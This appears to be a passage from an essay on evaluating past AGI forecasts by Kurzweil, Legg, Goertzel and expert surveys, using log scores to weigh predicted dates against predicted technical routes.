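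Aaronson reached much the same conclusion. He had placed the burden of proof only on people who expected a dramatic change, and so had treated his ignorance as a reason to expect things to stay as they were. A reader named Greg worried that Aaronson might now over-correct just because he happened to be wrong, which would be outcome bias applied to himself. But the calculation about the exponent uses nothing learned after 2009, so Aaronson could have found the mistake at the time.

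Some readers said they had seen the boom coming. The computer scientist William Gasarch thought anyone who claimed to have known in 2010 how much AI would change things either was lying to themselves or had a selective memory. That is too harsh on Legg, who had put his forecast in writing, but it's a sensible warning about everyone else. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how something turned out overestimate how likely it would have seemed beforehand.

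### Whether to trust a method that worked

Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, also commented on the essay. He had felt torn about Kurzweil for at least ten years. Some of the predictions seemed wildly optimistic to him, based on little more than the idea that some things grow exponentially, so this one will too. But he said that many had come true and that Kurzweil's record was certainly better than his own. He therefore trusted Kurzweil's predictions more than his own, and had moved closer to Kurzweil's side over the years.

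Norvig's position is more consistent than it sounds, because it requires only that Kurzweil's method be better than Norvig's own, not that it be good. A sceptic who dismisses Kurzweil also has a method, which is to ignore confident forecasts from simple curves, and it did worse in this case. Before the result, Aaronson could reasonably call the precision suspicious. Now that the method has succeeded where most experts failed, he would need a further reason to keep distrusting it.

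The success should not change his mind completely, however. Say that in 2009 he gave Kurzweil's method a 10% chance of being sound. A sound method would have picked the right decade half the time, and an unsound one a fifth of the time. After a success, the chance that the method is sound becomes

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 22%

So he should trust the method about twice as much as before but still think it is probably unsound. If a third of forecasters would have hit the decade through habit alone, his confidence in the method rises only to 14%. Kurzweil's success so far is that AI advanced enormously in roughly the period he said it would, but his date for AGI is still three years away.

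Aaronson's further reason is that the heuristic has failed elsewhere. This is a good kind of reason, but he doesn't list the failures or compare their number with the successes. Kurzweil's $1,000 computer would be one of the failures. A separate fault is that Kurzweil announced an exact year, which any calculation from a growth rate produces, without saying how far off it might be. Legg gave a range of 18 years around a similar date. The progress of AI since 2012 supports Kurzweil's general claim that cheap computing would bring powerful AI within a few decades, but it is only weak evidence for 2029 and not yet evidence for 2045.

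Sosa's example of the archer Diana, which also appears in 3:AM's interview *the virtue epistemologist*, applies to precision too. Diana is hunting and has to choose her shots. If the prey is distant and the light is poor, shooting may be bad judgement even if she hits. A forecaster who names one year on evidence that supports only a range of decades may show the same bad judgement, even if the year turns out to be right. Aaronson wondered whether he should decline to make predictions at all. That can be a skilful choice, but people still have to plan for something, and in 2009 his refusal to name a date amounted in practice to a forecast that nothing much would happen soon.

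### Foresight and influence

Forecasters can also make their forecasts more accurate by helping to bring about what they predicted. Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, a year after he published his forecast, and it became one of the leading AI companies. If AGI arrives in 2028, his own work will have contributed to it.

Other forecasters had influence without building anything. Kurzweil's book helped draw Legg into the field. Edan Maor, one of Aaronson's readers, observed that Yudkowsky's warnings had, ironically, convinced some of the people who later made the breakthroughs that AI was important. Ilya Sutskever, by contrast, worked to produce the result he foresaw. He had worked on the network that won the ImageNet contest, and he went on to co-found OpenAI. When Aaronson joined the company, he found that Sutskever explicitly believed a program would have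 to become intelligent to predict text well enough.

Forecasters who help bring about what they predicted deserve a different kind of credit, because influence is a different ability from foresight. If a woman says that a bakery will open on her street next spring, and then opens one, she deserves credit for the bakery. She was right, and not by luck, but that is no reason to trust her about where the next supermarket will open. We credit forecasters for foresight because we want to know whose judgement to trust about events they don't control.

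The best evidence of Legg's foresight therefore comes from predictions whose outcomes he could not affect. He had no part in building the supercomputers that reached 10¹⁸ operations per second two years after he expected them to. Gato, which came close to his idea of a proto-AGI, is weaker evidence because his own company, DeepMind, built it. It is harder to say how much he affected the date of AGI. The ImageNet network came from Toronto, the transformer from Google and GPT-3 from OpenAI, so much of the progress might have happened without DeepMind. But DeepMind's success also encouraged its rivals, and we can't know how the 2010s would have gone without it.

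Making a forecast come true is hard. Goertzel tried for more than twenty years to fulfil his own and failed. Legg needed some foresight to judge which methods would improve with more computing power, even if DeepMind's later work was engineering and management. He deserves credit for both the foresight and the work, but a scorer should not count the same success twice.

If AGI does great harm, forecasters who helped to build it will have to answer for their part in that harm, however accurate their dates were, while someone who only predicted it in 1999 will have nothing to apologise for.

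## Scoring a date and a route together

Sosa's archer helps to separate skill from luck, but gives no way to measure how much better one forecast was than another. Measuring that requires a rule that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. A common choice is the log score, which can score a date and a route together. According to *Scoring Rules*, the forecasting site Metaculus bases all its scores on the log score.

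### The log score

A forecaster's log score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. A probability of 1 scores 0, 0.5 scores −0.69, 0.1 scores −2.30 and 0.01 scores −4.61. Scores closer to zero are better, and each tenfold cut in the probability lowers the score by another 2.30.

Scoring people by the probability itself would be simpler, but it would encourage them to exaggerate. Yudkowsky's *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* gives the example of a light that flashes red 60% of the time, and blue and green about 20% each. Each round, a player divides a dollar among the colours and wins whatever she put on the one that flashes. She wins an average of 44 cents a round if she divides it 60, 20 and 20, but 60 cents if she puts it all on red.

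With the log score, exaggeration costs more than it gains. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of AGI in the 2020s is *q* and announces *p*. Her expected score is

*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

This is highest where its slope, *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), is zero, which happens only when *p* = *q*. If she believes 0.6 and says so, she scores −0.67 on average, but if she says 0.9 to sound impressive, she scores −0.98. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) add that proper rules encourage careful forecasts as well as honest ones.

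The log score can't have made the forecasters of the 2000s more honest, because they weren't competing for it. But scoring them now with a rule that rewards exaggeration would favour whoever happened to exaggerate in the right direction.

### Adding the route

The probability that a forecaster gets both the date and the route right is the probability she gave to the date, multiplied by the probability she gave to the route if AGI came at that date. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

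log P(date and route) = log P(date) + log P(route given date)

Yudkowsky's essay starts from a requirement and derives the scoring rule from it. A forecaster must get the same total whether we score her two predictions separately or jointly, as one combined prediction. Because the probabilities multiply and the scores have to add, the rule must be logarithmic.

Consider three invented forecasters from 2005. The first belongs to the AGI movement, is fairly confident that AGI will arrive in the 2020s, and expects it to use an integrative architecture. The second relies on hardware trends and has no strong view about software. The third is a sceptic who thinks AGI is very unlikely to arrive that soon, but that neural networks would be the most likely route if it did. Suppose AGI then arrives in the 2020s through neural networks.

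| Forecaster | P(2020s) | P(neural networks, given the 2020s) | P(both) | Date score | Route score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.69 | −2.30 | −3.00 |
| Hardware | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.92 | −0.92 | −1.83 |
| Sceptic | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | −3.00 | −0.69 | −3.69 |

The movement forecaster has the best date score, but the hardware forecaster scores higher when the route is also counted, since he gave 3.2 times as much probability to what happened. She still beats the sceptic, because she gained more on the date than she lost on the route. The parts do not always add up exactly due to rounding.

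If she had been so sure of her architecture that she gave neural networks only 0.01, her joint probability would fall to 0.005 and her score to −5.30, far below the sceptic's. She would tie with the sceptic if she gave neural networks 0.05. So whether the movement forecaster deserves more credit than someone who dismissed the whole idea depends on how much probability she gave the route that worked.

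Nobody knows that number for the real movement. Goertzel and Pennachin wrote in 2007 that AGI might come by methods unrelated to theirs, which seems to imply a number above 0.01. But Goertzel's 2014 hypothesis that general systems differ in kind from narrow ones suggests a low number for scaling in particular.

A poll from 2012 and 2013 offers some indirect evidence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 170 respondents, 72 of them from AGI conferences, were asked which approaches might contribute most to machines that could do most human jobs. Cognitive science got 47.9%, integrated cognitive architectures 42.0% and neural networks 39.6%. The groups did not differ significantly, except over copying the brain in software, which 46% of the AGI group chose and none of the most-cited AI researchers did. So by then the AGI movement does not seem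 to have been more dismissive of neural networks than other experts were. But respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked, and chose nearly five on average, so the percentages aren't probabilities. The poll also began just after the Toronto network's success at ImageNet.

Müller and Bostrom also found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. If the same was true in the 2000s, most people did not derive their dates from their favourite architecture, and P(route given date) was about the same for every date.

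### Why not another rule

Many researchers prefer the squared-error rule, which is also proper. It compares each probability with 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others, squares the differences and adds them up, so lower is better. Suppose there are three possible outcomes: AGI in the 2020s through neural networks, AGI in the 2020s by another route, and anything else. The movement forecaster who gave neural networks 0.01 scores 1.49, which beats the sceptic's 1.85. If we split "anything else" into ten periods and spread each forecaster's probability for it evenly over them, she scores 1.26 and the sceptic scores 1.04. The sceptic now has the better score, although neither forecaster has changed the probability they gave to what happened.

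The log score avoids this because it uses only the probability given to the actual outcome. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* argues that any reasonable score should use only that probability, and proves that the logarithmic rule is the only proper one that does when there are more than two outcomes. The log score is also consistent with Bayes' rule. If someone had trusted the three original forecasters equally in 2005, Bayes' rule would now divide that trust in proportion to their joint probabilities, giving 68% to the hardware forecaster, 21% to the movement forecaster and 11% to the sceptic.

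Weather forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which takes account of how far the forecast's probabilities lie from the outcome. This is useful for dates, since missing by two years is better than missing by forty. But Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, shows that a given forecast always gets its best CRPS when the outcome falls at the median, even if the forecaster thought that outcome impossible. Someone who gave equal chances to AGI in the 2020s and the 2060s, and no chance to the decades between, would get her best score if it arrived in the 2040s. The CRPS also can't score the route, because neural networks and cognitive architectures don't lie on a scale.

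The log score still depends on how the scorer defines the outcome. Today's agents combine a language model with memory, tools and sometimes a proof checker, and a scorer might classify that as an integrative design. If the movement forecaster had given such designs a probability of 0.7, that classification would raise her joint score from −3.00 to −1.05. The scorer should therefore decide in advance what separates the routes, for instance by asking whether most of the system's general ability comes from a trained network.

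### Scoring the real dates

None of the forecasters discussed so far published a probability for both the date and the route, so a scorer has to start with the dates, and even these need some reconstruction.

Legg gave 2025 as his most likely year and 2028 as his average, and in 2011 he called his curve log-normal, meaning a lopsided bell with a long tail towards later years. If the curve starts in 2010, the peak comes after 15 years and the average is 18:

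peak = e^(μ − σ²) = 15

average = e^(μ + σ²/2) = 18

Dividing the mean by the mode gives e^(1.5σ²) = 1.2, so σ is about 0.35 and μ about 2.83. The middle 90% of this curve runs from 2019 to 2040, which extends later than Legg's published range of 2018 to 2036. In a 2011 interview he instead gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

The simplest assumption for the AGI-09 survey is that probability is spread evenly between the medians of 2020, 2040 and 2075. The same method works for Legg's interview. The method treats the survey's medians as one person's forecast, which they weren't, and a date for the Turing test as a date for AGI.

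The obvious comparison is the poll at the AI@50 conference in 2006. Müller and Bostrom obtained the full results from the organisers. The question was about the earliest that machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, and 123 people answered:

| Answer | People | Share | Years covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% | To 2016 |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 2% | 2017–2031 |
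| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 11% | 2032–2056 |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% | After 2056 |
| Never | 50 | 41% | – |

To compare the poll with the other forecasts, I treated these shares as probabilities and spread each one evenly over the years it covers. The next table gives the probability of each outcome, with the log score in brackets. The scores use unrounded probabilities.

| AGI arrives in | Legg, fitted curve | Legg, interview | AGI-09 survey | AI@50 poll |
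|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2020s | 62% (−0.48) | 36% (−1.03) | 20% (−1.61) | 1.6% (−4.12) |
| The 2030s | 27% (−1.32) | 18% (−1.70) | 20% (−1.61) | 4.0% (−3.23) |
| The 2040s | 4% (−3.13) | 18% (−1.70) | 11% (−2.17) | 4.6% (−3.09) |
| 2050 or later, or never | 0.7% (−4.98) | 10% (−2.30) | 39% (−0.95) | 84% (−0.17) |

People who think AGI has already arrived can use the top row now. In that row, Legg's fitted curve gave the outcome 38 times as much probability as the poll did, and the survey gave it 12 times as much as the poll. But the expert panel published in June 2026 had a median of 2050 for its demanding definition, so the bottom row is a serious possibility too. In that row, the poll scores best and Legg's fitted curve scores very badly.

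Someone who is unsure which outcome will happen can average the scores, weighted by the probability she gives each outcome. If she gives the four outcomes 40%, 30%, 10% and 20%, the survey averages −1.53, Legg's interview −1.55, his fitted curve −1.90 and the poll −2.96. The survey narrowly beats the interview even though she thinks the 2020s are the most likely decade. It beats the fitted curve by more because the curve gives almost no probability to dates after 2050. If she instead gave the 2020s 60% and the others 25%, 5% and 10%, the fitted curve would beat the survey, and the poll would still come last.

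Scoring by decade instead of by exact year does not distort the comparison much. The fitted curve gives AGI about a 6% chance of arriving in 2028, the survey 2% and the poll 0.16%. If AGI does arrive that year, scoring the exact year lowers all the scores by about 2.3 and hardly changes the gaps between them.

The poll scored badly partly because of its question. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports Muehlhauser's warnings that many of the respondents were probably students and that some may have thought "every aspect" of intelligence included consciousness. Another question at the same conference supports the second warning. When the organisers asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, only 14% said never, and another 14% said 11 to 25 years. Spreading the 11-to-25-year share over its years in the same way puts about 9% in the 2020s,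 for a score of −2.40. This is still worse than the AGI-09 survey's score, but much closer to it than the first question's.

Taken literally, "never" means a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If AGI arrives, no other forecasts could repair those 50 people's scores. The economist Reinhard Selten complained that the log score makes this an "unforgivable sin". McCutcheon replies that someone who really gave a possibility no chance at all would lose any number of bets on it, and that the remedy is easy, since a forecaster who gives it even a one-in-a-trillion chance loses only about 28 points. That is a good answer for people who state probabilities, but the people at AI@50 were choosing from five options, and many who chose "never" would presumably have admitted to a small chance if asked.

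If AGI comes in the 2020s, scoring the route as well as the date is unlikely to put the AI@50 poll ahead of AGI-09. Even if everyone at AI@50 had been certain that AGI would use neural networks, the AGI-09 respondents would still have the better joint score as long as they had given neural networks a probability of more than about 8%.

### A forecast that depended on funding

Goertzel predicted AGI within ten years if people really tried, and he says they didn't. Anyone scoring the forecast has to decide whether to count it as void or wrong.

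*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) explains that prediction markets void such a forecast and refund the bets if the condition does not come true. McCutcheon gives a reason for doing the same. Suppose someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a 70% chance, but they disagree about how likely the die is to show a six. The coin lands heads, so neither learns anything about the die. It would be odd to give them different scores, and the log score gives them the same one. Goertzel's ten-year forecast is similar because its condition never came true.

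Forecasters don't escape scoring altogether, though, because they usually have a view about the condition as well. Imagine two people in 2006 who agree that the chance of AGI within ten years is 50% with proper funding and 5% without. One thinks there is a 60% chance of funding, the other 10%. What happened was no funding and no AGI, to which they gave

0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38

0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855

Their scores are −0.97 and −0.16. They had the same beliefs about AI, so the optimist scores worse only for misjudging the funders. Goertzel never gave a probability for funding, so this part of his score has to stay blank. But he stated the condition from the start, in the full title of his 2006 talk, "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)".

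"If we really try" is still a poor condition for a forecast, because the forecaster can always say afterwards that nobody tried hard enough. The AGI-09 survey at least named a sum, $100 billion a year according to Goertzel and colleagues. Assuming that funding hardly changed the respondents' dates, so whether the money came makes little difference to their scores.

Companies did eventually spend on that scale, but mostly after neural networks had begun to work. If AGI arrives during the boom, that will not show that the same money would have produced it in 2009. Alexander illustrates the general problem with elections. A bad economy may follow a party's victory only because the economy was already bad and helped the party win. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying such questions with a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what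 happens. They cannot run the same test on history to see what OpenCog would have done with a billion dollars in 2006.

Legg's forecast had a condition too, that nothing like a nuclear war would happen. So far nothing has, and his forecast counts in full.

### A year without probabilities

Kurzweil predicted AGI in 2029. If he meant a 100% chance of that year, his logarithmic score will be either zero or minus infinity, as it would for nearly everyone who has named a year. He can't have meant that, so the scorer has to supply the missing probabilities.

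One approach is to treat the predicted year as the point when AI becomes more likely than not to exist. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* applies this approach to public predictions, and also records when each suggests that AI is less likely than not to exist. This adds little to what the forecaster said, but it doesn't specify how the probability is spread on either side of the date.

To give Kurzweil a log score, we have to add a spread to his date. Suppose we use a log-normal curve that starts in 1999, has its median at 2029 and has the same σ (width on a log scale) as Legg's fitted curve. That curve puts about 38% on the 2020s, which scores −0.96. Doubling σ lowers the probability to 21% and the score to −1.54. Both scores beat the survey's −1.61, but only the first beats the −1.03 from Legg's interview, so the ranking depends on a number that Kurzweil never stated.

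A scorer who does this should use the same spread for everyone and choose it before looking at the results. It may be more honest to report only how many years off each forecaster was. The CRPS of a single date is this same number, and Du's objection to the CRPS doesn't apply here because a single date puts no probability on other years for the score to ignore. But forecasters who gave only a year should not then outrank those who gave a range, because a range like Legg's gives readers useful information about how unsure the forecaster was.

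### Predictions that come due first

Scoring can begin before AGI arrives. The joint score can cover every part of a forecast, so each milestone along the way adds its own logarithm, and AGI adds another when it arrives.

Each part of a forecast must be scored using its probability given the parts already scored. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 20% chance of passing a certain mark on one mathematics benchmark, and a 20% chance of passing the same mark on another. If the two usually rise together, she might give the second an 80% chance once the first has happened. Her score if both happen is then ln(0.2 × 0.8), or −1.83. Scoring them as if they were independent gives −3.22, which penalises her twice for the same mistake. Few forecasters publish these conditional probabilities, so most reviews only count hits and misses.

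Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, is a good example. In October he compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters (people with excellent records on other subjects), AI researchers, company leaders and himself. Some of his own forecasts came from a panel he had joined in August 2025:

| Question | Todd's forecast | Result |
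|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | On track in October |
| Combined yearly revenue of the leading AI companies | $225 billion by the end of 2026 | Possibly too high |

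He counts three of his five formal forecasts as inside his range and two as much too slow. He blames two errors. In early 2025 he set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and a faster new one, and the faster one continued. He also thought of benchmark gains in percentage points instead of multiples. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so an equal step from 10% leads to 20%, not 12%.

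His worst miss was in mathematics, where he gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem by the end of 2027. AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, so his forecast scores −2.66. The typical AI researcher in a December 2024 survey expected this to take until about 2054, and Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that it would happen that year.

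Todd thinks the company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that anyone who had expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have been about right. He also checked an especially aggressive forecast, the scenario *AI 2027*, and says events have moved at 70% to 90% of its speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, put the pace at about 65% in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, and later raised it to about 75%. They got the 65% by averaging over categories of prediction, while averaging the same data over individual predictions gave 75%.

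Their method has an advantage over the log score, which measures how badly a forecast missed but not in which direction. Readers can use a pace of 65% to calculate a new date. In the scenario, AI went from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would make that transition between late 2027 and the middle of 2029.

Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated AI depends on which questions he looked at. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that typical forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking, but their typical forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Todd, who is no sceptic, expected a lower FrontierMath score even a year later.

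How useful an intermediate result is as evidence also depends on the definition of AGI. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or GDP by now. If AGI means doing people's jobs, this small effect may be better evidence about its date than the mathematics, and it does not suggest that AGI will be early.

### Whether the route should count

Du remarks that a forecast's true value depends on how useful it is to the people who rely on it. Usefulness is a better guide than any theorem to whether to score the route, because people need forecasts for different things.

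An official in 2005 deciding how long the state could keep assuming that people will work until 65 would need to know when machines will be able to do most jobs, but not whether they will use logic engines or neural networks. Only the date score would matter to her, and the movement forecaster had the best one, at −0.69.

A safety researcher in 2005 needed to know both the date and the route. If she expected something like Novamente, she might have worked on how to inspect a store of labelled facts and check each step of the system's reasoning. A large neural network instead has billions of weights, and working out what they represent is a separate research field. Some of her work, such as thinking about what goals any powerful system should have, would have carried over, but much of it would not, and she would have discovered this with fewer years left. The hardware forecaster, who divided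 his probability more evenly, would have been the most useful to her. The movement forecaster would have told her to hurry but led her to study the wrong kind of machine. She would have had little reason to start if she had listened to the sceptic, who named the right kind.

Most people are somewhere between these two. We could give the route a weight *w*:

score = log P(date) + *w* × log P(route given date)

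For any positive *w*, forecasters still maximise their expected score by reporting their true probabilities, because this holds for each part of the score. The movement forecaster wins at *w* = 0 and the hardware forecaster wins at *w* = 1. The lead changes at about *w* = 0.16, when the route counts about a sixth as much as the date. If the movement forecaster had given neural networks a probability of 0.01, she would also fall behind the sceptic once *w* passed 0.59.

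Some planners who seem to need only the year also need to know the route. If a small team with a clever design had built AGI on ordinary computers, nobody would have needed many new power stations for it. Scaling requires enormous data centres, so an electricity company that believed the movement's dates and route in 2005 would have had the right decade but planned for too little demand.

Publishing the date score and the route score side by side is therefore better than giving only the total. The official can ignore the route score and the safety researcher can add the two scores, so nobody has to accept the scorer's view of what the forecast was for.
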